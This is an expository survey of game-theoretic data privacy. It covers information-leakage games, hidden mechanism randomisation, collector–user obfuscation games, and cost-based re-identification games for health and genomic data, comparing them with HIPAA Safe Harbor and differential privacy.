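In the leakage model of du Pin Calmon and Fawaz, the adversary's loss is −log q(s|o), where q(s|o) is the probability it gave to the true secret after seeing the release. The loss is near zero if that probability was close to one, and infinite if it was zero. For three or more possible secrets, this logarithmic loss is the only smooth loss that depends only on the probability given to the true secret and is lowest in expectation when the adversary reports its actual beliefs. Neural networks trained to act as the adversary commonly minimise it.

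To find the adversary's best report, write p(s|o) for its posterior. The expected loss after release o is

−Σ p(s|o) · log q(s|o) = −Σ p(s|o) · log p(s|o) + Σ p(s|o) · log[p(s|o)/q(s|o)], with each sum over s.

The first term on the right is the entropy of the posterior, which the adversary cannot change. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals the posterior. The adversary therefore minimizes its loss by reporting its posterior. Its average loss over all releases is then the conditional entropy of the secret, H(S|O).

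In the three-place phone example, the adversary's loss before any release is 1.36 bits. After the phone sends "home", the posterior is 75 per cent home, 20 per cent office and 5 per cent clinic, and the loss falls to 0.99 bits. An adversary who ignored the release and kept the prior would have a loss of 1.18 bits, and the difference of 0.19 bits is the divergence of the posterior from the prior. After "clinic" the loss rises to 1.55 bits, but the average over all three outputs is 1.18 bits.

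The adversary's average gain is H(S) − H(S|O), the mutual information between secret and release. The prior fixes H(S), so a releaser who wants to maximise the adversary's loss has to minimise mutual information. This game is no longer linear on both sides, but von Neumann's theorem still applies if the payoff is convex for the side that minimises it and concave for the side that maximises it. A convex function's graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points, and a concave function's graph never falls below it. For a fixed report the loss is linear in the releaser's table, and for a fixed table it is convex in the adversary's report. Publishing the table first therefore does not disadvantage the releaser here either, provided the adversary's stated probabilities are kept slightly above zero to avoid infinite losses.

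Mutual information is a useful target because limiting it constrains every adversary with a bounded loss, as well as those with logarithmic loss. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014) proved in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* that if an adversary's loss never exceeds L in absolute value, the release reduces its expected loss by at most 2√2 · L · √I, where I is the mutual information in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

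The bound is useful only when very little leaks. The phone table leaks 0.18 bits, or 0.127 natural units, so for an adversary whose loss is 1 for a wrong guess, the bound allows a gain of 1.01. That adversary was wrong half the time before the release, and the release lowered its error probability by 0.14. To guarantee a gain of at most 0.14 with this bound, the releaser would have to cut the leakage to about 0.0035 bits.

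Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz showed that finding the mechanism with the least leakage is a convex problem, which standard software can solve, if the utility loss is an average distortion. Makhdoumi and colleagues also measured usefulness by logarithmic loss, so that the release must carry at least a set amount of information about the data the user is willing to share. This problem, which they call the privacy funnel, is not convex, because the releaser must keep one mutual information high while making another low. Their algorithm starts by releasing the shareable data unchanged. It then repeatedly merges the two outputs whose merger reduces leakage most, and stops when any further merger would make the release too uninformative. The resulting rule is deterministic and may not be optimal.

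### Hiding the draw

A releaser holds a secret bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has two mechanisms, one that releases the bit unchanged and one that flips it first. An adversary who knows which mechanism ran learns the secret. If the releaser tosses a fair coin to choose between them and hides the outcome, a released 1 is equally likely to come from a 0 or a 1, and the adversary learns nothing.

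This is not true of money. If a coin toss decides whether a lottery winner's prize comes from a chest of 100 coins or a chest of 200, she can expect 150 coins whether or not she learns which chest it was. The 2022 version of *Information Leakage Games* contrasts this with two oracles, one that always tells the truth and one that always lies. An oracle's answer settles a yes-or-no question if you know which oracle gave it, and is useless if you don't.

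Hiding which mechanism the releaser drew never helps the adversary. An adversary who knew the draw could ignore it, so knowing it cannot lower the adversary's average score. The score against the hidden mix is therefore at most the weighted average of the scores against each mechanism, which makes the payoff a convex function of the releaser's probabilities. For example, a hidden mix that releases the true value of the secret bit three times in four leaks 0.19 bits, although each of its two mechanisms leaks a full bit on its own.

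*Information Leakage Games*, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Kawamoto and Palamidessi, builds on this observation with games in which the adversary can also act on the system, for instance by choosing a query. The adversary knows its own choice, so its payoff is linear in its own probabilities. The payoff is also convex in the releaser's probabilities, so the minimax theorem applies and an equilibrium exists.

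Choosing among mechanisms at random and hiding the choice is itself a mechanism, whose table is the weighted average of the tables of the mechanisms in the mix. Any random mechanism, including the phone's, is equivalent to a hidden random choice among deterministic rules. A releaser can therefore publish the whole table and still benefit from hiding which rule was drawn.

But the draw can leak in other ways. Two programs may take different amounts of time to run, or some outputs may be possible under only one of them. The coin mechanism of the previous section leaks in the second way, because only heads can produce a report other than the fixed place.

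Hiding the draw can also make the release useless to its legitimate reader. *Information Leakage Games* gives an example that avoids this, in which Don wants to learn whether he is richer than Alice. A trusted server compares their fortunes, and Alice may intercept the reply. Don secretly chooses whether the server answers the question or its opposite, so he can decode the reply and Alice cannot. This does not work for a location app, because the company that needs the location is also the adversary, and hiding the draw from the adversary hides it from the legitimate reader too.

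If the payoff is the smallest ε for which the mechanism satisfies differential privacy, a mix with a visible draw has the larger ε of the two mechanisms, however rarely the releaser uses the worse one. If the draw is hidden, the mix's ε is at most that large. In the bit example, each mechanism alone has an infinite ε, the hidden three-to-one mix has an ε of ln 3 (about 1.1), and the hidden even mix has an ε of zero. The 2022 paper proves that these games also have equilibria.

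Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition*, analysed a more practical case. A program compares an entered password with the true one bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch, so its running time reveals how much of the entry was right. In their three-bit example, the adversary's best guess before any attempt is right 44 per cent of the time. The releaser can vary the order in which the program checks the bits. If the adversary knows the order, one particular entry raises its success rate to 93 per cent under all six possible orders, so choosing the order at random doesn't help. If the releaser chooses among the six with equal probability and hides the choice, the success rate is 66 per cent for every entry. Checking all the bits every time would keep it at about 44 per cent, but takes far longer for long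 passwords.

### Order and visibility together

To compare all the cases, Alvim and colleagues use one small game. The secret is again a bit with equal odds. The releaser runs one of two programs, and the adversary supplies an input, 0 or 1, and then guesses the secret from the output. Program 0 multiplies the secret by the input, so it always returns 0 on input 0 and returns the secret on input 1. Program 1 returns the flipped secret on input 0. On input 1 it returns the true secret a third of the time and the flipped one otherwise. An adversary who knows the program guesses right with these probabilities:

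| | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Program 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Program 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The next table gives the adversary's chance of guessing right when both sides play as well as they can:

| Order of moves | Adversary learns which program ran | Adversary never learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Releaser draws first | 1 | 5/7 |
| Neither sees the other's choice | 4/5 | 5/7 |
| Adversary picks the input first | 2/3 | 1/2 |

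In the top left cell, the adversary sees the program before choosing its input and always picks the input that exposes the secret. If the adversary sees only the releaser's probabilities, the releaser can run Program 0 with probability 2/5, which gives the adversary a 4/5 chance on either input. That is the same chance as when neither side sees anything, so the harm to the releaser comes from revealing the program itself.

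If the releaser never reveals which program ran, it can lower the adversary's chance of guessing the input to 5/7 by running Program 0 with probability 4/7. If it also sees the input before choosing a program, it can lower that chance to 1/2, which is no better than a blind guess. To do so, it always runs Program 0 on input 0 and runs it with probability 1/4 on input 1.

In these zero-sum games, hiding the draw never hurts the releaser, and neither does seeing the adversary's action first. A side never gains by revealing its actual move, unlike the committed releaser in the re-identification example. Whether the releaser should prefer a hidden draw or a view of the adversary's input depends on the game. In the game above, seeing the input is better because it holds the adversary to 2/3 rather than 5/7. If Program 1 always returned the flipped secret, hiding the draw would be better, because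 input 1 would expose the secret whenever the adversary knew which program was running, while the hidden mix would hold the adversary to 2/3.

Alvim and colleagues compare a releaser who draws a program after seeing the input with one who draws a complete plan in advance, with a program for each input. Standard game theory treats the two as equivalent, and they are equivalent here too, because the adversary supplies only one input and all that matters is how likely each program is on that input. The paper wrongly concludes that the equivalence fails for leakage, reporting that the adversary's chance of success is 4/7 against advance plans and 1/2 against later draws. An advance plan can also hold the adversary to 1/2 if the releaser plans to run Program 0 on both inputs with probability 1/4, and otherwise to run the program whose number matches the input. The releaser then always runs Program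 0 on input 0 and runs it a quarter of the time on input 1, the same probabilities as when it draws after seeing the input.

### When the data collector moves first

In the location game the user moves first and the company reacts. Jeffrey Pawlick and Quanyan Zhu, engineers at New York University, have the company move first. It announces how much noise it will add to the data it collects, and users then decide whether to add their own. They chose this order because companies publish their privacy policies before people decide whether to install obfuscation tools such as TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends decoy search queries.

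Pawlick and Zhu (2016), in *Two-Party Privacy Games*, solve the case where a collector publishes the average of N users' numbers and the adversary is an outside reader. Each user adds noise of variance σ_S² to her own number, and the collector adds noise of variance σ_L² to the average. For a given N, the loss of accuracy and ε both depend only on the total T = σ_S² + Nσ_L², since the loss is T/N and ε is a constant divided by T.

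The users have a preferred total amount of noise and add whatever the collector doesn't. If the collector promises a small amount, the users add that much less, which leaves accuracy and privacy unchanged but the collector worse off. In equilibrium, either the users add all the noise or the collector does. The collector adds it only when the number of users exceeds a threshold, about 1,000 with the paper's sample values. The threshold rises as the users care more about privacy relative to the collector.

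The printed threshold is somewhat too low by the paper's own formulas. Just above it, the collector's ideal amount of noise barely exceeds what the users demand, and the collector would still save money by adding none. The model also makes the harm from a noiseless release infinite, so somebody always adds noise. Pawlick and Zhu acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since many people use services that add none.

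*A Stackelberg Game Perspective on the Conflict Between Machine Learning and Data Obfuscation* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2016) treats the collector itself as the adversary and the harm from full exposure as finite. Users who obfuscate face a flat cost, such as the time it takes to learn a tool. Each user's noise protects her fully but spoils only one data point among many, so users who obfuscate tend to add a lot of it. The collector can prevent this by promising to add enough noise itself that the remaining privacy gain is not worth the flat cost. In the numerical examples, the promise benefited the collector when the flat cost was 20 or 30, but not when it was 10, because the collector would have needed to add too much noise.

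Pawlick and Zhu (2017), in *A Mean-Field Stackelberg Game Approach for Obfuscation Adoption in Empirical Risk Minimization*, derive explicit conditions for a collector that trains a predictor on the data. For each user, A_S is the value of an accurate predictor, P_S the harm from complete exposure and C_S the flat cost of obfuscating. For the collector, A_L is the value of accuracy and C_L the flat cost of adding noise. N is the number of users, and ρ is the weight of a penalty that keeps the predictor simple. There are three outcomes:

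- If P_S − C_S < A_S, users send true data without any promise, and the collector makes none.
- If P_S − C_S > A_S and 1/(ρ²N) < ln(A_L/C_L) · ln(P_S/(P_S − C_S)), the collector promises noise and users add none of their own.
- If P_S − C_S > A_S and the other inequality is reversed, the collector promises nothing, users add as much noise as they can, and the data become worthless.

A promise therefore benefits the collector when users would otherwise obfuscate and there are enough of them for the collector's noise to average out. A collector that values accuracy more is more likely to make one, because it has more to lose from obfuscation. A promise is less likely when users fear exposure more, because satisfying them takes more noise. The last logarithm should be squared, because in the paper's own formula ε falls with the standard deviation of the noise, not its variance. The correction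 changes the number of users required but not the direction of these effects.

Two assumptions make the promise of noise more likely to prevent obfuscation in this model. The first concerns levels of promised noise at which each user would obfuscate only if most others did, so that it is stable for everyone to obfuscate and also for no one to. Pawlick and Zhu select the outcome without obfuscation because users are better off there. The second is that a single user can add unlimited noise, enough to ruin the predictor for everyone, including herself. This makes obfuscation less attractive in the model than it would be to one person among millions.

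The conditions determine when the collector benefits from promising to add noise, but not whether it would keep the promise. Once users have sent true data, the collector does best by adding no noise, which avoids C_L and gives it the full value A_L. The model rules this out by treating the announced noise as binding. In practice, the collector has to give up the ability to cheat, and Pawlick and Zhu name two ways to do so. It can add the noise inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read, or it can collect the data at low resolution so that it never receives the detail. Without one of these, users who foresaw that the collector would break its promise would obfuscate anyway.

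## When an attack costs money

In the 2015 re-identification game by Wan and colleagues, the adversary, unlike the one in the location game, may decide that an attack is not worth its cost. Wan and colleagues were responding to protection designed for the worst case. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Game theory points to new DNA data privacy solutions* (2021), Zhiyu Wan complains that data managers tend to imagine an attacker with unlimited capability who doesn't mind losing money, so they overestimate the risk and may share no data.

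### One record at a time

The releaser, such as a hospital, plays a separate game for each patient's record. It removes the name and decides how precisely to state fields such as age, race, sex and ZIP code (the US postal code), which also appear in outside lists. It could release an age of 22 as 22, 20–25, 20–29 or 0–50, or withhold it. A level of detail, g, specifies one version of each field.

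Releasing a record at level g is worth v(g) to the hospital. Wan and colleagues compute this as

v(g) = V · (1 − I(g)/I_max),

where V is the value of the exact record and I(g) is the information lost. Each field adds to I(g) the logarithm of the number of exact values that the released version could stand for. An age of "20–29" adds log 10, and an exact age adds log 1, which is zero. I_max is the loss from removing every field.

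With r(g) as the chance that an attack succeeds, L as both the hospital's loss and the adversary's gain from a success, and c as the cost of attacking, the average payoffs are:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Releaser | v(g) | v(g) − r(g) · L |
| Adversary | 0 | r(g) · L − c |

The adversary sees g before it decides, so the hospital can solve the game by backward induction. The hospital works out the adversary's reply to every level of detail, then picks the level that gives the hospital the highest payoff.

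This always finds the best level, but the number of levels grows quickly. Four fields with 6, 4, 2 and 6 versions have 288 combinations, and ten fields with six versions each would have about 60 million.

A faster method relies on coarsening a field never raising the record's value or the adversary's chance of success. The levels form a lattice, with the exact record at the top, the empty record at the bottom, and a link between any two levels that differ by one step in one field. The search starts at the top. If the adversary would not attack there, the search ends, because no lower level is worth more. Otherwise it moves to the best level one step down and repeats until no single step down improves the payoff.

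The lattice search can stop too early. Suppose an exact record is worth $1,200 and matches only one person. Coarsening the age or the ZIP code alone still leaves one match, but coarsening both leaves 80, which is enough to deter an attack. Each coarsening lowers the record's value by $100, and L is $300. The exact record yields $900, a single coarsening yields $800, and both together yield $1,000. Because either coarsening alone yields less than the exact record, the search stops and releases the exact record. Wan and colleagues note that the search would find the optimum if it went on to check every level not yet ruled out, though this would take longer.

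In their test, the lattice search took 15.8 milliseconds against 268.1 for the full search, and lowered the releaser's average payoff by about $0.30. They report that 99.47 per cent of its answers were optimal, but also that the adversary's average payoff fell from $2.43 to $0.12. These two results are hard to reconcile. The answers that were not optimal affected about one record in 190, which could not cause such a fall, because no single attack earns more than $296. Prasser, Gaupp and colleagues later built a version of the game into ARX, a free program for anonymising data (*An Open Source Tool for Game Theoretic Health Data De-Identification*, 2017).

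### A group of seventy-five

Wan and colleagues take the chance of success to be r(g) = 1/n(g), where n(g) is the number of people in the population who fit the released record. An adversary who finds n people on an outside list can do no better than pick one of them at random. The attack then earns L/n on average and costs c, so the adversary stays away when

n(g) ≥ L/c.

The case study uses L = $300 and c = $4, so a record is safe from this adversary if at least 75 people match it. The value of the data, V, affects whether the hospital finds it worthwhile to deter the attack, but not how many matches are needed to deter it.

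An older standard, k-anonymity, requires every released record to look the same as at least k − 1 others, but it does not specify how to choose k. The game derives k from the adversary's finances, although the result is only as accurate as the estimates of L and c.

The cost of $4 comes from the people-search site Intelius, which charged $3.95 for a basic report. Wan and colleagues knew of no fine that any regulator had imposed for re-identification, so they based L on fines for breaches of health data. They averaged the fine per record over eight recent cases, which gave $325.95, and rounded it to $300. The fines ranged from $1.80 to $1,689 per record, and the average counts each case equally regardless of its size. Dividing the total fines by the total number of records gives about $8, and at that value two matching people would be enough.

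### The comparison with Safe Harbor

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, gives hospitals two ways to turn patient records into data that the law no longer covers. Under the Safe Harbor rule, they remove or coarsen 18 kinds of identifier. They may keep race, sex and exact ages below 90, but only the first three digits of a ZIP code. Alternatively, an expert can determine that an "anticipated recipient" is very unlikely to identify anyone. Wan and colleagues designed their game for the second route and compared it with the first.

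The researchers took 32,561 records from an extract of the 1994 US census. They kept each person's age, race and sex and assigned a Tennessee ZIP code at random, weighted by where people of the same age, race and sex lived. They set V, the value of sharing one record, at $1,200 because a project funded by the National Institutes of Health had received about $22.3 million and shared 18,663 records, or roughly $1,200 per record.

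One of the records describes a 48-year-old Asian woman in ZIP code 38363. In the game, the hospital's best choice is to remove her race and sex and keep her exact age and ZIP code. Her record then matches 96 people, so an attack would earn $3.13 on average, less than its $4 cost. The adversary does not attack, and the hospital's payoff is $1,049.70.

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital would keep the woman's race and sex and shorten her ZIP code to 383**. Only seven people fit that description. An attack earns $42.86 on average, or $38.86 after costs, so the adversary attacks and the hospital's payoff falls to $776.30. Safe Harbor shortens the ZIP code for everyone, although this woman was easy to find because of her race and sex.

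The printed formula for v(g) gives about $996 for the game's release instead of $1,049.70, so the case study may use a different measure of the loss from removing race and sex. With either figure, the game does better than Safe Harbor for this record.

Wan and colleagues also solved two restricted versions of the game. In the No-Attack version, the releaser may choose only levels of detail at which the adversary would not attack. In the Safe Harbor-friendly version, the release must be at least as coarse as Safe Harbor requires, so that a hospital could easily justify it to a review board. This second restriction addresses a worry that Bradley Malin, who worked on the game, raises in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Game theory reveals new ways to protect de-identified data* (2015): it may be hard to convince a regulator to treat the balance between privacy and research as a game.

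Averaged over all the records, the results were:

| | Safe Harbor | Basic game | Safe Harbor-friendly | No-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releaser's payoff per record | $852.06 | $1,195.50 | $852.51 | $1,169.80 |
| Adversary's payoff per record | $0.43 | $2.43 | $0.05 | $0 |
| Records attacked | 873 | 7,122 | 295 | 0 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.7% | 5.0% | 3.1% | – |
| Expected re-identifications | 58 | 359 | 9 | 0 |

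These figures correct two apparent errors in the original paper. Its table swaps two rows of probabilities between Safe Harbor and the basic game. The text has them the right way round, because 7,122 attacks with a success rate of 5.04 per cent give the reported 359 re-identifications, and 873 attacks at 6.68 per cent give 58. The paper also gives Safe Harbor's payoff as $852.06 in the table and $869.84 in the text. The lower figure must be right, because the Safe Harbor release is always an option in the Safe Harbor-friendly game, so that game's payoff of $852.51 can't be lower than Safe Harbor's.

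The basic game gives the hospital its highest payoff but exposes about six times as many patients as Safe Harbor does, because accepting some successful attacks costs the hospital less than coarsening the records further. Preventing all attacks costs the hospital only $25.70 per record, about 2 per cent of its payoff, and it can still release 62.7 per cent of records in full.

The comparison in dollars is much less informative than it looks. If the hospital released every record in full and an adversary correctly named every patient, the hospital would still keep 1,200 − 300 = $900 per record, more than it gets under Safe Harbor. Since releasing the data with no protection beats Safe Harbor at these values, it is not surprising that the game's solution does too. The $1,200 is also a research grant, and it seems unlikely that the grant would have been almost a third smaller if the hospital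 had shared three-digit ZIP codes. The stronger argument for the No-Attack release is that it shares more data than Safe Harbor while giving this particular adversary no reason to attack.

### Attacks in two stages

An adversary may combine several sources. In 2013, Gymrek and colleagues identified people from anonymous genomes this way. Men usually inherit both their Y chromosome and their surname from their father. The Y chromosome contains short tandem repeats, places where a short piece of DNA repeats a number of times that varies between male lines. They looked up each genome's repeat counts in public genealogy databases, where users had posted their own counts and surnames. They then searched public records for people with the inferred surname and the donor's age and state.

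*Using game theory to thwart multistage privacy intrusions when sharing data* (Wan, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2021) models this attack as a masking game. The releaser is the person the DNA belongs to. She chooses which attributes to share and which to mask, and her choice s earns her a benefit b(s). The adversary sees what she has shared and what is missing, then decides whether to attack at a cost C.

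Let p₁(s) be the probability that the first stage finds the right surname, and p₂(s) the probability that the second stage then finds the right person. An adversary can also skip the first stage and search by age and state alone, which succeeds with probability p′(s). The adversary does not know the masked values, so it estimates p₁(s) as p̂₁(s). It uses the surname stage only if p̂₁(s) · p₂(s) exceeds p′(s), so its estimated probability of overall success, p̂(s), is the larger of these two values. It attacks only if L · p̂(s) exceeds C.

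The releaser can predict this decision by making the same calculation. But she knows her own surname, so she can compute the true probability of success, p(s). She picks the s that maximises

b(s) − L · p(s) · a(s),

where a(s) is 1 if the adversary attacks and 0 if it does not. Because she uses the true probability and the adversary uses an estimate, she can benefit from its mistakes. If the shared data point to the wrong surname, the adversary may pay for an attack that is bound to fail.

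Wan and colleagues tested the game on a simulated population of 600,000 people. In each of 100 runs, they drew 1,000 people who might share their data, 20,000 records for the genealogy database and 20,000 for the public records. Each of the 1,000 people had a year of birth, a state and 16 repeat counts to share or mask. The results imply that sharing everything was worth $100 to a person and that being identified cost $150. They compared the game with several simpler policies, and the first run gave these averages:

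| Policy | Value of data shared | Expected share of people re-identified | Releaser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 76% | −$13.31 |
| Random masking | 15% | 0.6% | $13.83 |
| Opt-in game (share all or nothing) | 30% | 5.6% | $21.64 |
| Masking game | 86% | 0.5% | $85.22 |
| No-attack masking game | 85% | 0 | $84.94 |

The opt-in game does badly because people can share only everything or nothing. About 30 per cent shared everything and, by the figures above, ran an average risk of 19 per cent. In the masking game, people could hide the few markers that made them identifiable and share the rest. As in 2015, ruling out attacks altogether cost very little.

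The surname stage is powerful against people who don't protect themselves. The adversary could identify 19 per cent of them when they shared only their year of birth and state, and 76 per cent when they also shared their repeat counts. The stage achieved much less when people played the masking game. They shared 91.5 per cent of the value of their data if the adversary had no genealogy database, and defending against the surname stage lowered that by only about six percentage points.

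The payoffs leave out one drawback for researchers. People mask the markers that would identify them, so the gaps in the shared data are not random, and an analysis that treats them as random may be biased. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Masking at random would avoid it, but people could then share far less data at the same level of privacy.

### Craig Venter's missing markers

The 2021 paper also applies the game to a real person, the geneticist Craig Venter, whose genome is public. Wan and colleagues took 50 repeat counts from it and compared them with 58,218 records from Ysearch, a genealogy database that has since closed. Using all 50 counts, they found that the best match was the surname Venter, with a confidence score of 0.67. A search on Intelius for that surname and his year of birth, state and sex returned two people, one of them Venter. Without the surname, about 157,681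 people in the United States matched those three details.

Sharing everything therefore gave the adversary an even chance of success and gave Venter a payoff of 100 − 0.5 × 150 = $25. Masking counts one at a time lowered his payoff slightly at first, because each masked count reduced the benefit while the surname stayed the same. After nine, his payoff was $21.61. With the tenth, the best match changed to Karlsson and its score fell below the attack's threshold of 0.5. The attack then failed, and his payoff rose to $95.93.

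The 2015 lattice search would have failed here because it stops when no single step improves the payoff, and every path to the better release began with a loss. The faster method used in 2021 continued through the nine losses. In the simulated runs, it took about 94 seconds per 1,000 people, while the exhaustive search took more than two hours and gave approximately the same results. The published results also list sharing nothing as Venter's best choice in the opt-in game, for a payoff of $0, which must be a mistake if sharing everything was worth $25.

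Venter's protection depends on the adversary searching the database in the expected way. In the model, the adversary chooses whether to attack but uses a fixed method to infer the surname. A cleverer adversary would realise that people mask the markers that lead to the right name. If it saw ten missing markers and a weak match for Karlsson, it might look further down the list for surnames that those markers could have confirmed. The phone that swapped its three places in a cycle had the same weakness. Wan and colleagues concede that their players do not reason fully about what the other side knows, and suggest a Bayesian game as the next step.

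### Nobody collects the fine

The main objection to both games is that they use the same amount, L, for the adversary's gain and the releaser's loss. In the 2015 case study, the adversary gains $300 from a successful attack because a regulator would fine the hospital $300, even though the hospital would pay the fine to the government. Wan and colleagues made the two amounts equal "to keep things simple" and say that it would be easy to separate them.

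Suppose the adversary gains G and the hospital loses L. The adversary then does not attack when n(g) ≥ G/c, regardless of L. The fine affects only the hospital's loss. If a re-identified record were worth $20 to a marketing company, five matching people would be enough to deter it. If a newspaper would pay $10,000 for a politician's diagnosis, deterrence would take 2,500. The figure of 75 is right only if the adversary's gain equals the average fine.

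Wan and colleagues (2021) suggest that higher penalties for privacy breaches could encourage people to share data, and Slobogin, Tellis and colleagues (2025) repeat the suggestion in *A decade of research on genetic privacy*. In the model, this works if the adversary pays the penalty, because that raises the cost of an attack. A higher fine on the hospital, however, would make attacks more profitable under the model's assumptions.

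Wan and colleagues used sensitivity analyses to test how much their results depend on the values they assumed. Multiplying V, L and c by the same factor doesn't change either player's choices, so in 2015 they held one fixed and varied the other two. On average, the hospital coarsened its records less than Safe Harbor requires whenever L was at most $4,200 or V was at least $100. The adversary attacked fewer than 30 per cent of records whenever L was at most $1,000, for any V up to $1,500. When they varied one value at a time, all three games gave the hospital a higher payoff than Safe Harbor did.

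Raising L in these tests makes an attack more tempting and also makes the hospital more careful, whereas raising G alone would only make an attack more tempting. The tests that vary the cost come closer to answering the objection, because the decision to attack depends only on the ratio G/c. Raising the cost from $4 to $90 has the same effect on that decision as lowering the gain from $300 to about $13, and raising the gain to $10,000 has the same effect as lowering the cost to 12 cents.

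In all the 2015 tests, the hospital knows the new values and adjusts its release to them. Patients are more at risk when the hospital is wrong about these values. The 2021 paper tests such mistakes by letting the adversary's true cost and the sizes of the two outside databases differ from what the releaser believes. In most cases, the resulting error in the average payoff was much smaller than the gap between the masking game and the opt-in game. This is reassuring about moderate mistakes, but we can learn little from an average about the few people whose records are worth far more than the rest.

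A hospital that misjudged the adversary's motive would still have some protection. If every released record matches at least 75 people, each attack has at most a 1 in 75 chance of success. An adversary who attacked all 32,561 records in the No-Attack release would therefore identify at most about 434 people on average. Safe Harbor might do better against such a determined adversary, because three-digit ZIP codes usually leave much larger groups of matching people.

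Willemson, in *Fifty Shades of Personal Data*, raises two further difficulties. Some people's records are worth much more than others', so a single G for everyone is unrealistic. The adversary may also pay once for a resource that covers the whole data set, rather than paying for each record separately as the $4 rule requires. It should then compare that one cost with the sum of the expected gains over all the records. If each of the 32,561 records matched exactly 75 people, the gains would add up to about $130,000, and the attack would be profitable with any list that cost less.

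Willemson concludes that profitable attacks are practically inevitable, because even a small chance of identifying someone is worth something if the first step is free. This conclusion is too strong, because he admits that his model leaves out the risk of punishment and the cost of turning a name into money, for example by blackmail, and these could easily outweigh a small expected gain. His point that society benefits from shared data while the people in the data bear the harm is more convincing. In the 2015 game, harm to patients counts only through the fine that the hospital pays.

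Some adversaries are not after money. Wan and colleagues mention someone who breaks into a recipient's computers and steals the data, perhaps for other reasons, and they accept that their "zero risk" therefore understates the true risk. The limit of one success in 75 would still apply to such a thief, but only if the thief knew nothing about the patients beyond the released fields and the outside list. For example, the record of the 48-year-old woman in ZIP code 38363 matched 96 people once the hospital had removed her race and sex, but anyone who already knew that she was an Asian woman could narrow these to at most seven.

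## When the adversary's prior knowledge is unknown

The location games assume that the adversary has the same prior as the phone user. She might estimate that prior from last month's movements, but she cannot know what else the adversary has learned about her. An adversary with better information can infer her location more accurately than the equilibrium predicts.

Take the secret with two values again, with A as home (probability 0.7) and B as the clinic (0.3). The four mechanisms below have the same utility loss, and all of them leave an adversary who holds the user's prior wrong 20 per cent of the time. Now suppose the adversary can also tell what kind of day it is. In one case, the chance of a clinic visit is 50 per cent on half of the days and 10 per cent on the others. In another case, it is 90 per cent on a quarter of the days and 10 per cent on the others. Both average 30 per cent,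 so the user's prior is correct but less detailed than the adversary's. The best possible guess is then wrong this often:

| Release | Adversary has the user's prior | Adversary knows the 50% and 10% days | Adversary knows the 90% and 10% days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Hiding Bs | 20% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Faking Bs | 20% | 12.1% | 8.2% |
| Mixture | 20% | 16.9% | 10% |
| Flipping one report in five | 20% | 15% | 10% |

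Knowing which days are the 50 per cent days does not help the adversary without a release, because "home" is still as good a guess as any. With the faking mechanism, however, this knowledge cuts the adversary's error from 20 to 12.1 per cent, because on quiet days the adversary can dismiss a report of the clinic as a decoy. In the last column, the adversary learns nothing useful from the mixture or the flipping rule, but still learns some secrets from hiding and faking.

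### A bound that holds for every prior

Of the four, only the mixture and the flipping rule satisfy differential privacy, which limits what any adversary can gain in terms of its own error. If p(o|s) ≥ e^(−ε) · p(o|s′) for every output and every pair of secrets, then for any prior π, any distance d and any fixed secret s′,

min Σ π(s) · p(o|s) · d(ŝ,s) ≥ e^(−ε) · p(o|s′) · min Σ π(s) · d(ŝ,s), with each minimum over guesses ŝ and each sum over s.

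Adding this up over all outputs shows that the adversary's error after the release is at least e^(−ε) times the error before it. The flipping rule has an ε of ln 4, so at least a quarter of the error remains whatever the adversary knew beforehand.

A quarter of nothing is nothing, though, and Shokri notes that no mechanism can guarantee a minimum error against arbitrary knowledge, since the adversary may have learned the exact secret elsewhere. He therefore combines differential privacy with an error floor d_m for an adversary who holds the prior the user believes has already leaked. The joint program is the earlier linear program for that floor with one more set of inequalities:

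p(o|s) ≤ e^(ε·D(s,s′)) · p(o|s′), for every output o and every pair of secrets s and s′.

This is the condition of metric differential privacy, with D as the distance. Once the user fixes ε and D, the exponential is a constant, so the program stays linear. It has a solution whenever the floor is attainable, because a phone that always reports the same place satisfies the new inequalities for any ε and leaves the adversary with its original error.

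If D is a distance in kilometres, the bound for arbitrary priors depends on the distance between the places the adversary considers possible. Suppose ε is 0.9 per kilometre. An adversary who has narrowed the user's position to places within 1 kilometre of each other keeps at least 41 per cent of its error. If the adversary considers every place on a map 17 kilometres across, the guaranteed share is less than a millionth.

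### What the extra constraint cost in Lausanne

Shokri tested the joint program on phone traces from the same 15 by 8 kilometre area of Lausanne as the 2012 study. He divided the area into a grid of 20 by 15 cells, picked 10 people at random, and estimated their priors in the same way. He used straight-line distance for both d and D, and set the utility loss to 1 for any wrong cell.

For each person, he set ε to six values from 0.15 to 0.9. At each value, he found the differentially private mechanism with the lowest utility loss and measured the adversary's error under the best attack. He then minimized utility loss twice more, first requiring only that the adversary's error be at least that large, then requiring both that error and differential privacy. As ε rose, the adversary's error fell to below 1 kilometre. The mechanism that met both requirements had the same utility loss as the one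 that only had to be differentially private, and both lost much more utility than the one that only had to meet the error requirement.

The differentially private and joint mechanisms had to have the same utility loss. The error floor was set to the adversary's error under the differentially private mechanism, so that mechanism already met every condition of the joint program. For the same reason, the mechanism with only an error floor could not lose more utility than the other two, and the informative result is how much less it lost.

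In a more informative round, Shokri varied the two requirements independently, with ε from 0.2 to 1 and the error floor from 0.5 kilometres up to each person's maximum. The adversary's error under the joint mechanism matched the higher of its errors under the two separate mechanisms. The joint mechanism's utility loss also matched the higher of their losses, which always came from the differentially private mechanism. In these runs, users who already wanted differential privacy could therefore add an error floor without losing more utility.

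This does not always hold. Suppose that only one mechanism has the lowest utility loss for a given ε, and that it leaves the adversary's error below the required minimum. Any mechanism that satisfies both ε and the error requirement must then lose more utility.

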